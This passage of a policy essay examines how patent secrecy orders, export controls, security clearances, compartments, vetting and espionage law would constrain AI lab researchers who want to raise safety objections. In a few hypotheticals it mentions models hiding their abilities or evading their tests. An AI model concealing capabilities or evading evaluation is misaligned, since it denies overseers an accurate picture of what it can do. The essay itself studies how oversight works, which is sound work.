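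Warren saw little harm in that kind of limit. He could find no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. His point is harder to apply to AI safety, where the debate is often about whether a model can do something at all, and a company can dismiss a warning that comes without evidence. The Federation of American Scientists had told the court that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might produce the same conflict, with details too dangerous to publish and policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

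### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a private company's research can become legally secret when the company applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows defence agencies the applications that might matter to national security. If an agency head considers that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the Patent Office could do little beyond pointing out that an invention was already public, and that only the agency could end an order.

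The committee harshly criticized the system. The number of orders in force peaked at 6,149 at the end of 1958 and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. By 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. It had rejected ten of them and settled three before they reached court.

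Secrecy orders could also outlast the secrets they protected. In 1963 the government put one on a company's patent application for radar-absorbing tiles, which the Air Force had classified. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of classified scrap would have been expensive, but the secrecy order remained until 1975.

A secrecy order goes to the patent applicant, but it also binds other people who know about it. An employee who knows of the order commits an offence if she wilfully discloses the invention without permission, even if she never signed anything. She may have had no say, because her employer decides whether to seek a patent. A lab can avoid the risk of an order by keeping a method as a trade secret, which is how labs protect many of their most valuable training ideas. Secrecy orders are an unreliable way to make frontier research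 secret because they don't cover what a company chooses not to patent.

### Export controls and the letter of June 12, 2026

Export controls can keep information from some of a lab's own employees without classifying it. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If the technology requires a licence for that country, an American engineer needs one before explaining it to a colleague from there, even if neither of them has signed a secrecy agreement.

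On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign destination or any foreign person, including those in the United States. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide, including its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, and it could impose similar controls on another company's next model.

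For those 18 days, foreign staff could not test either model to check a safety claim, even if they had helped to build it. An American colleague who gave them access would have risked violating export controls. The licence requirement, as Just Security describes it, did not stop employees from criticising the models or the government's decision. But staff without access would have found it harder to gather new evidence, and they might have hesitated to criticise the department that was deciding when they could return to work.

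The rules can apply even when the government has not singled out a model. Just Security argues that some of a model's outputs may be controlled technology, so testing whether a model can help with a chemical weapon could release controlled information to the person running the test. If that person is foreign, the company may need an individual licence for her and must keep her off the work until it is granted. Separate rules on military technology set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects labs to exclude some employees from weapons-related tests altogether. It also recommends that labs log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. The logs would help to catch spies, but managers could also see from them which employees had been collecting evidence of a dangerous capability.

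### Secrecy by request

Researchers sometimes keep work secret without any legal order. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, describes how, before the Manhattan Project existed, the first scientists to study nuclear fission in the United States voluntarily limited what they published. They broke with a long academic tradition because they saw that the work might lead to a bomb.

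The NSA sought a similar arrangement with academic cryptographers around 1980, after an attempt at compulsion failed. In 1978 it had obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was trying to patent. It dropped the order within months, after public protests. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then called for a dialogue with researchers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The scheme was voluntary, so authors could refuse to submit a paper, and they could publish one over the agency's objections. Davida, a member of the group, published a dissent opposing any such restraint.

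In 2026 the NSA was dealing with companies. As late as July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. But in private talks that had begun that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the administration that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

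The administration asked the companies to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News said they had. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and both said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. The talks had been secret for months when press reports revealed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the week before December 5. The Reuters story was the first to reveal Google's.

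On December 5 the two companies confirmed in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies did not mention a pause in the statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. It would be odd for them to endorse that view if they had halted such research themselves.

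There were good reasons for some silence. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet while its owners repair it, and replacing the encryption that protects the internet takes years. Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. But the anonymous sources said researchers at the companies were frustrated. One complained that the leading American labs had almost come to a standstill just when attention was on weaknesses in old algorithms. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

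Suppose an Anthropic cryptographer disagreed with the pause in October. She could argue against it inside the company, although access restrictions may have limited how many colleagues could discuss the findings with her. She could also resign and say in general terms that she thought the company was handling its cryptography research badly.

Revealing that the weaknesses existed would have been riskier for her. If Anthropic found them in its own research, without government money or classified data, the government did not own them, and Executive Order 13526 gave officials no clear power to classify them. The company could still have fired her or sued her for breach of confidence. Federal trade-secret law would have protected a confidential report to an official only if she was reporting a suspected violation of law, and it is not obviously illegal for a company to pause its own research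 at the government's request. California's SB 53 probably would not have helped either, because her complaint was about a halt to research, not a catastrophic danger from a model.

Revealing the NSA's request could have been more serious. The agency's messages to the company and its analysis of the findings are government information about cryptology, so officials could classify them. Neither Reuters nor Axios reports whether they did. If executives had received the request in a classified briefing and then told their staff only that the work was on hold, an employee would not have known she was repeating a secret. A cautious lawyer would probably have told her to say nothing about the NSA.

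The academics of 1980 were in a stronger position than lab employees in 2026 because they owned their results, and most needed little more than a desk and a library to continue. The NSA had to persuade scattered researchers in public, and any of them could refuse. In 2026 the agency needed the agreement of three companies that owned the models, the computers and the findings. Once those companies had agreed, an employee who wanted to continue the research had no comparable model to use elsewhere.

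The rules the NSA is now considering would go beyond a request. Besides covering clearances, they would give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result a company obtained with AI. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it. They could not use the government's procedure for challenging the classification, because they would no longer be authorised to hold the information.

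## What must a company and its staff accept to do classified work?

If the NSA did require clearances for cryptographers at AI companies, it could grant them through an existing system. The National Industrial Security Program governs private firms that handle government secrets, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains its rules. A lab accepts those rules to win classified contracts, and each employee who works on the contracts personally accepts further conditions.

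### Clearing the company

A lab first needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding that a company may hold classified contracts. It can't apply for one itself. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for a particular piece of work that requires access to classified information. The company must be based in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct, and the agency that oversees it must judge that it poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Lab leaders who wanted to read the government's secret cyber benchmarks would first have to persuade an agency that the government needed them to have access.

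The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets companies and staff for the Defense Department, does not publish how long a facility clearance takes. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. DCSA's target is to finish 90 percent of this vetting within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and the rest within 30.

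The lab must appoint a security officer, an official in charge of the insider-threat programme and a senior manager with ultimate authority over the site. All need clearances and must normally be US citizens. One person may hold more than one post. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already recruiting people with suitable experience.

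The senior manager must stay fully informed about the classified work, but other directors and executives may know nothing about it. The government can require them to get clearances or let the board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must declare that the person will have no access and holds no position from which to "adversely affect" the company's performance of classified contracts. Halting a classified project could count as adversely affecting performance, so a head of safety with that power would probably need a clearance. If she couldn't get one, the company would probably have to remove her authority over the project, and an engineer with doubts about it could no longer bring them to her.

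A facility clearance can also affect research the lab does outside the contract. If a cleared company develops something new and believes the government may need to classify it, the company must protect it as classified and ask the interested agency to decide. The government can classify the research only if it meets the ownership condition and incorporates classified information the company received earlier, so purely commercial work should stay unclassified. But until the agency decides, a cautious security officer could stop most of the lab from discussing the work.

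### Foreign investors

The government must also decide whether a foreign interest could use its influence over the company to get classified information or disrupt the contract. A "foreign interest" can be a foreign government, a foreign company or anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so a foreign founder with a large shareholding counts. The lab must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form and report significant changes. Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a lab, and the remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

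| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
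| Controls the company and keeps a voice in running it | Special security agreement | The investor can't hold a majority of board seats, and access to Top Secret and some other information usually needs a further government decision |
| Controls the company but gives up its vote | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the investor's shares |

Foreign loans and sales can raise the same concern as foreign shareholders. The government can ask a company to end a contract with a foreign customer, for example, or to earn less of its income abroad. A lab that sells its models worldwide might therefore put its classified work in a separate unit, which the rules list as a remedy.

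Under every arrangement in the table except the board resolution, the board must set up a permanent security committee. Its outside members must have had no previous involvement with the company or the foreign owner. Their task is to protect classified information, and the rules don't require them to judge whether a model is safe. They may therefore not be a good audience for an employee who distrusts her managers, even though they are independent and would have the clearances to hear her.

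### Secure rooms and separate networks

Some classified documents need only be kept in an approved safe, but intelligence material that requires special access must be kept in a SCIF, the type of secure facility where Aschenbrenner wanted all AI researchers to work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes sites with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers that have no connection to outside networks. In some zones, staff may not carry phones or fitness trackers. Managers divide the work between rooms, and few people can enter more than one.

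The government must approve a company's computer system before anyone uses it for classified information. Users have to accept monitoring, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the results can be used against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Guards may inspect bags at the door. Employees may not discuss classified matters on ordinary telephones or in public places.

Suppose a tester discovers that a model has been hiding some of its abilities. At an ordinary lab, she could post the transcript in a company chat channel, and people from several teams might be arguing about it by the next day. On a classified project, she would write it up inside the secure room, on a network that most of her colleagues can't use. She couldn't work on her argument at home or send it to a friend on another team for a second opinion. Even if the friend had a clearance, wanting to check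 a colleague's concern probably wouldn't count as a need to know.

Staff without clearance may still know that a classified project exists, because the document that sets out a classified contract can be public. They could therefore object to the customer or the stated purpose, but they would have trouble answering a manager who said the secret details were reassuring.

The more of a lab that moves into classified facilities, the more people would lose their ordinary means of discussion. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable governments. He proposed starting with small sites that run models but do not carry out the main stage of training. Full-scale, government-owned data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and admit only vetted people. A company with modest needs can rent a service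 provider's approved classified systems instead of building anything, an option described in the report of a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026).

Nevo also told AI Frontiers that the strictest protection would apply only to small groups working directly with frontier models, because most lab work doesn't require direct access to the full set of weights. If a lab followed that plan, most researchers could keep talking freely about most things. But Nevo was describing protection against theft, and an agency that classified test results or training methods would also restrict people who have no direct access to the weights.

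### Clearing a researcher

Before the lab can put one of its red-teamers, an American citizen, on a classified contract, it must establish that she needs access for a specific task. It must also put forward as few people as possible, and it may not build up what the rules call a "cache" of cleared employees. A lab that sought clearances for its whole safety team so that they could debate the project together would probably break this rule, unless the contract gave each of them work to do.

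The employee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. A company security officer checks that it is complete but may not use the answers for anything else. Investigators then check her criminal and financial records and may interview her friends and family. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

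Government officials judge the results against 13 guidelines in a directive called SEAD 4. Their subjects include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, LawAI warns that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage experts from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

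None of the 13 guidelines makes criticism of government policy a reason to refuse a clearance. But they count the unauthorised release of an employer's proprietary information against an applicant. A researcher who once leaked company documents to warn the public about a model could therefore have trouble joining the classified project, while a colleague who saw the same problem and said nothing would have no such leak on his record. The effect on arguments inside the project is harder to predict, because someone who cares about rules and discretion may never call a journalist but may be quite willing to make a formal complaint.

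If a single government project put researchers on an intelligence agency's payroll, the screening could go further. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* lists loyalty, discretion and strength of character among the qualities agencies look for in recruits. Some agencies add a psychological or medical examination, and the process takes 9 to 12 months on average.

Clearances for contractors' staff are a little faster. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's averages for April to June 2026. An initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance, the level below, took 197 days, including 117 to decide.

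These averages include every case, while older official figures left out the slowest tenth. By the older method, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the investigation stage at 60 days for a group of cases that includes Top Secret clearances. DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an optimistic account of automation, in which software makes many small decisions and passes them to a person. The averages do not yet show an improvement from months to hours.

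An employee can sometimes start classified work before her clearance is final. The government may grant her temporary access, usually for no more than a year, if it has found no adverse information about her. It can withdraw that access if such information turns up later, and she has no right to appeal. She therefore has particular reason to avoid trouble until her final clearance arrives.

Slow clearances make it difficult to get a second opinion. If a classified model behaved strangely in testing, the project could not consult an expert at another lab or a university until that expert was cleared. LawAI, which studied how the government could recruit outside AI specialists in an emergency, found that Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. The model might be in use long before the expert was allowed to examine it.

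The delay also gives cleared employees some leverage. If a researcher with rare skills leaves, her managers may need eight months to clear a replacement, and they can't keep spare people ready. Her threat to leave would be strongest while she could still find similar work elsewhere. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work at a startup instead.

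The researcher must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government, in front of a witness, before she sees anything classified. If she refuses, the company must deny her access and report the refusal. The next section covers the agreement's legal force and what happens if she loses her clearance.

### Compartments

A clearance alone may not get an employee into the project. The most sensitive classified information is divided into compartments, each open only to people individually admitted to it. One type of compartment protects intelligence sources and methods. Another, the special access programme, protects other particularly sensitive information. The agency responsible for the information decides whom to admit, so the lab can't admit a trusted colleague on its own authority.

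Even companies already in this system find admission slow. According to NISPPAC, an industry representative said at the March 2026 meeting that there had been no progress for over a year on problems with nominating people for compartmented intelligence work. For someone with a safety concern, the greater problem is that two teams might each see a minor fault in the same model without learning that the faults are dangerous together. Someone with access to both compartments could make the connection, but would often be a senior manager with a stake in the project's success.

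### Continuing checks and reports on colleagues

Vetting continues after an employee starts work. Until the early 2020s, the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years. It now uses continuous vetting, which combines automated record checks with further inquiries when a check produces an alert. ClearanceJobs reports that roughly 984,000 industry workers are enrolled. An alert may concern a debt or an arrest that has nothing to do with the employee's opinions. Until it is resolved, it can stop her from moving to another contract or a special access programme, and industry representatives complain that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts.

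She must also report foreign travel and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals under a separate directive, SEAD 3. At a frontier lab, this could include a friendship with a colleague. The company must report attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to draw sensitive information out of her. A journalist's questions about the project could fall under that rule, even if she refused to answer.

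The rules also require the company to run a programme that gathers and reports signs of an insider threat. Every cleared employee takes yearly training in recognising those signs and reporting colleagues. The company must tell the government about "adverse information", meaning anything that reflects badly on a cleared person's integrity or character, or suggests that she may not protect secrets. It can't rely on rumour or innuendo, and the programme's staff must learn about civil liberties and the consequences of misusing records. But a company that makes a required report may be immune from a defamation claim, and the government can withhold the identity of a source to whom it promised confidentiality, so a researcher might never learn who reported her.

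Saying that a project is dangerous is not adverse information under this definition. But people often work out what they think by talking to someone they trust, and they may say things they don't mean. If an employee told a colleague that she was tempted to give the project's results to a newspaper, he would have good reason to think he must report her. She would be wise not to say it, and he might prefer that she not discuss her doubts with him at all.

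The company must also report to the government when an employee no longer wants access to classified information, and must include her reason. At an ordinary lab, she could ask for a transfer and explain why only to her manager. A researcher who gives up classified work because she thinks the model is unsafe has to decide how frankly to say so. Her reason would at least reach an official outside the company, but that official's job is to assess her eligibility for access to secrets, not the model's safety.

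Some security measures could make employees' objections more effective. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, as AI Frontiers describes. A lab could apply the same rule to copying model weights or switching off a safeguard. If the second person refused, a manager who wanted to go ahead would have to find someone else to approve it.

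### What happens to foreign staff

Ordinarily, only US citizens can get a clearance, so a permanent resident who has worked at a lab for ten years is as ineligible as a new arrival on a visa. Under the rules, contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. In rare cases, the government can grant a "limited access authorization" to a non-citizen whose unusual skills are urgently needed for a specific contract, when no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization doesn't cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, intelligence information, or material on securing government communications.

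Just Security notes that company-level figures are not public, so nobody outside the labs knows exactly how many people this would affect. The best available substitute is the 2023 estimate of about 70 percent born or educated abroad. That is higher than the share who would be ineligible, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied in other countries. It also covers universities and other companies, so the figure for a particular lab could be well above or below it. LawAI says only that non-citizens make up a "significant portion" of AI experts in America.

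Staff from China would pose the greatest difficulty. Just Security cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. AI Frontiers puts the share of top-tier researchers who come from China at nearly half by some measures. Neither figure measures citizenship. A Chinese-born researcher who has become a U.S. citizen can apply for a clearance, but officials will look closely at her relatives and other ties in China, and she may wait longer or be refused.

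The export-control letter of June 2026 cut foreign staff off from two models for 18 days. Moving a lab's central research into a classified programme could restrict them to unclassified projects for years. The cleared team would also lose colleagues who might have asked why one government alone should control the technology, and a team made up entirely of that country's citizens may be less likely to ask.

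### How much does a smaller group matter? An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they show how quickly an insider check can weaken when fewer people know about a problem. Suppose n people know about it and each objects with probability p, independently of the others. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one objects with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

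| Informed people (n) | Chance that each objects (p) | Average number of objectors | Chance of at least one objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | About 99% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.25 | About 22% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 | About 5% |

In the first row, a typical employee is very unlikely to object, but the lab can still expect someone to. Need-to-know rules and compartments could reduce the informed group to 50, as in the second row, without making anyone less willing to object. In the third row, each person is also less willing, perhaps because of screening, monitoring or fear of prosecution. For 50 people to match the first row, each would need about a 9.5 percent chance of objecting, 19 times the original figure. That is possible, since members of a small expert team may feel more responsible than people in a crowd of 1,000, who can each assume that someone else will speak.

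Silence can be much more likely than the formula implies, because real colleagues do not decide independently. People on the same project have passed the same screening and often rely on the same managers for information. Suppose that nine times out of ten the managers present a problem so reassuringly that nobody objects, and that otherwise each of 1,000 people objects with probability 0.05. Each person's average chance of objecting is still 0.005, but the chance of at least one objection falls from 99 percent to about 10 percent.

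Dependence can also make an objection more likely. Two researchers who each hold half the evidence may stay silent alone but act once they compare notes, so a calculation based on what each would do alone underestimates the chance of an objection. The same is true if 50 people take turns in a post whose holder always objects to a serious problem. Each has a 2 percent chance of being the one to object when a problem arises, so the formula gives a 64 percent chance of an objection, when the true figure is 100 percent.

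One objection can also lead to others, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did. Later objections make it harder for leaders to dismiss the first person as an eccentric. In a compartmented programme, a researcher may never learn that someone in the next room has already objected.

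## What may a cleared employee say, refuse or do after leaving?

A cleared researcher on a classified project may still argue with her managers, turn down work, resign and criticise the government in public. But for the rest of her life, she cannot decide for herself which facts from the project to reveal. A colleague who works only on the lab's commercial products has usually made promises to his employer alone, and the employer can release him from them.

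### The nondisclosure agreement

Before seeing anything classified, an employee usually signs Standard Form 312. As Niemeyer (2021) explains in the appeals court opinion *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, signers promise to "never divulge" classified information unless they have either officially verified that the recipient may have it or received written permission to share it. The promise also covers spoken remarks and unmarked papers. If she isn't sure whether a fact is classified, she must check with an authorised official before repeating it.

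If a cleared employee breaks her nondisclosure agreement, the government can withdraw her clearance, ask a court to stop the disclosure and claim any money she earned from it. The agreement does not override the federal laws that protect reports to Congress or to an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates complaints about it.

### The criminal laws

Breaking the agreement is not a crime in itself. Prosecutors rely on separate laws, which differ in what prosecutors must prove about the person's state of mind.

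| Law | What it protects | What prosecutors must prove about her state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793 | Documents and information relating to the national defence | She acted wilfully. If she passed on information without a document, she also had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Classified information about government codes and ciphers or the interception of communications | She acted knowingly and wilfully | 10 years in prison |
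| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Restricted Data on nuclear weapons and materials | She intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way | Life in prison if she intended it, 10 years if she only had reason to believe it |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Restricted Data disclosed by current or former staff of the government or its contractors | She knew, or had reason to believe, that it was Restricted Data and that the recipient was not authorised | A fine of $12,500 |

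The Espionage Act applies to more than spying. Its main section, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, begins with people who collect defence secrets with "intent or reason to believe" that someone will use them against the country. Later paragraphs apply to an employee who lawfully held a document but gave it to someone not entitled to receive it. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a US Navy analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to a British defence magazine. A jury convicted him, and in 1988 a federal appeals court rejected his argument that Congress had aimed the law only at spies.

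None of these laws has an exception for someone who acted in the public interest. Criminal law separates intent (what a person knew she was doing) from motive (why she did it). If a researcher sends a classified test report to a newspaper because she thinks the model could kill people, she has still sent it deliberately, knowing the newspaper had no right to it. Her motive might persuade a judge to shorten her sentence, but trial judges have usually kept evidence of motive from juries.

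She would have a slightly stronger defense if she had only described the danger aloud. Her lawyer could argue that she had no reason to think the information would harm the United States or help another country. But a description of how a model evades its tests might well help a foreign lab, and the Espionage Act does not require the jury to weigh that against any greater benefit to the American public.

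Section 798 is stricter still, and it could matter to lab staff who work on cryptography. In a 1979 spying case, the federal appeals court that covers California held that it was enough that officials had classified the information, and the jury did not have to decide whether they had been right to. An employee who published a weakness in a government cipher could therefore go to prison even if they were right that the NSA was hiding it for bad reasons.

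The uncleared colleague faces much less risk if he finds a similar fault in a commercial model and gives the evidence to a reporter. He may lose his job and have to defend a lawsuit. He could also be prosecuted if the evidence came from the classified project, because section 793 applies even to people who were never authorized to have the information.

A reporter can offer a source some protection. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the Justice Department from searching journalists' records in a national security leak investigation (Tameez, 2026, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists' records*). But investigators could still look for the source in the monitoring logs from the lab's classified network.

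### Facts and opinions

These restrictions apply to information, so a cleared employee may still publish her opinions. The Department of Defense's 2024 policy memo *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* recognises that current and former personnel have a constitutional right to express themselves as private citizens. The employee could call the race to superintelligence reckless, campaign for a licensing law or sign a letter like the 2024 "Right to Warn".

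An opinion can also reveal a fact. Evan Hubinger could say publicly that he put the risk of extinction from AI above 10 percent. If a researcher publicly gave the same estimate, then raised it to 40 percent a month after joining a classified project, readers would suspect that she had seen something alarming. She might not have broken the law, but a cautious security officer would have advised her not to share the new figure.

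A cleared employee who leaves must also be careful about classified information that the press has already published, because under Executive Order 13526 a leak does not declassify it. If a newspaper misreported a classified test result, her uncleared colleagues could debate the report online, but the people who knew the real result could not correct it.

Officials with the power to declassify could release a reassuring test result and keep a worrying one secret. A researcher who knew about both could say she disagreed with the official account, but she could not disclose the result that explained why.

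### Refusing the work

No law forces a private employee to keep working on a project. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial, but a lab employee who refuses a task on a military contract has at most broken her employment contract. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to defence orders, but Congress expressly excluded employment contracts from that power. The government therefore could not use the Act to make a particular engineer train a model, though it might order the lab to supply one.

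A cleared employee's refusal to work on a classified project may still have less effect than an uncleared colleague's refusal to work on a commercial one. The colleague can tell the whole company why he refused and ask others to do the same. The cleared employee can give her full reasons only to cleared people who need to know about the project, and many of them have already agreed to work on it.

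A cleared employee who refuses an assignment may lose only that assignment. The rules for judging clearances do not list refusal as a ground for revoking one, and a lab with plenty of commercial work could move her to another team. Her access would end because she no longer needed it, but a new employer could often reinstate her clearance if no more than about two years had passed.

Losing the clearance for cause is much more serious. She would have to disclose the loss whenever she applied for another clearance, and many defence companies could not use her. At a lab that sells most of its models to the public, she might still have a good career. In a single government project where every research post required a clearance, she would have to leave the field's main employer.

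### *Egan* and the limits on outside review

She would find it hard to get anyone outside the government to overturn that decision, because of a dispute between the Navy and Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and his history of drinking problems. It then dismissed him because every job at the base was sensitive. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

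Writing for the Supreme Court in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Blackmun (1988) held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, but not whether the Navy had been right to refuse the employee a clearance. A clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and Blackmun thought an outside body without expertise in protecting secrets could not reasonably second-guess it.

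He also wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Officials may grant one only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so they can refuse someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a person with close relatives in a hostile country.

Egan worked for the government, and the Court was interpreting a law about federal employees. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) stresses that the case was originally about what Congress had intended, although executive officials and scholars often cite it to support broad presidential powers. Lower courts have also extended it. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (OpenJurist), a woman sued after losing her clearance and then losing before a hearing examiner and an appeals board. A trial judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the decision, and in 1990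 the appeals court for California and other western states agreed.

Suing over the motive for a security decision is also difficult. Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* reports that Nathan Mowery accused two intelligence agencies of religious discrimination and retaliation. His case failed because the court would have had to review the merits of a decision about his security authorisation. A researcher who believed she had lost her clearance for criticising a model's safety would face the same objection if she brought an ordinary employment claim.

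The barrier has some exceptions. Blackmun allowed for cases where Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has done so for some reprisals against whistleblowers. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has let employees bring discrimination-law claims over knowingly false security reports. Whether courts can hear constitutional claims about clearances was still a recurring source of confusion in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*.

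### The appeal open to contractors' staff

A lab employee can use an appeal system inside the Defense Department, which dates from another Supreme Court case. The department had taken away the clearance of William Greene, an engineer and executive at a defence contractor, on the word of people he had no chance to question. In 1959 the Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower ordered a system of hearings the next year.

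The department must first send the employee a written statement of its reasons. She has 20 days to answer and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. She may bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and question the people who gave evidence against her, with exceptions for confidential sources and classified material. The government must prove any facts she disputes. She must then persuade the judge that giving her access is clearly consistent with national security, and any remaining doubt counts against her.

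If she loses, a three-member board can review the decision for errors, but it won't consider new evidence. The judge and the board members all work for the Defense Department, although they are independent of the investigators.

This system would do little for someone whose managers quietly removed her from a project. If the company stops sponsoring her for classified work before a hearing begins, the case usually ends, unless the government had already suspended her clearance and she asks in writing to continue. She also can't use the system to argue that she needs to know about a particular test. Intelligence compartments have separate appeals, in which the agency that controls the secrets makes the final decision.

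### Leaving with secrets

A cleared researcher can resign on the same terms as an uncleared one. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so the government could not simply order civilian researchers to stay. If it wanted to restrict departures, as Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed, it would probably need contract terms such as long notice periods or the loss of deferred pay.

A cleared employee who leaves must return every classified document and file. Keeping a test report at home can violate section 793 even if she never shows it to anyone. She must also keep secret any classified information she remembers. Joe Benton could leave Anthropic for the evaluator METR and discuss security incidents at his old employer. But a researcher who had learned from classified tests that models can hide a certain ability could not tell METR to look for it.

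She would face the same problem at another lab. Teaching her new colleagues a classified training method would be a disclosure, even if it would make their models safer. Her resignation would still deprive the project of her labour, but her new employer would gain less from hiring her.

### Prepublication review

Many people who have held clearances must also submit their writing to the government before they publish it, a duty called prepublication review. The leading case concerns Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book in 1977 about the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon. He had promised to submit his writing for review but did not submit the book.

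In the lawsuit that followed, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled in 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*, that Snepp had to give up his profits from it. An author can therefore break the agreement without revealing anything secret. Three justices dissented. In a later case, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2022) relied on the Court's description of a voluntarily signed agreement as "a reasonable means for protecting" secrets.

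Five former national security employees challenged the prepublication review system in 2019. They argued that its rules were vague, gave officials too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. One of them, Richard Immerman, had submitted a history of the CIA, which agencies redacted extensively. He appealed and eventually published about 80 percent of what they had first cut. Melvin Goodman waited 11 months for the CIA to review a book about his career there. He believed the agency wanted all its changes to spare itself embarrassment.

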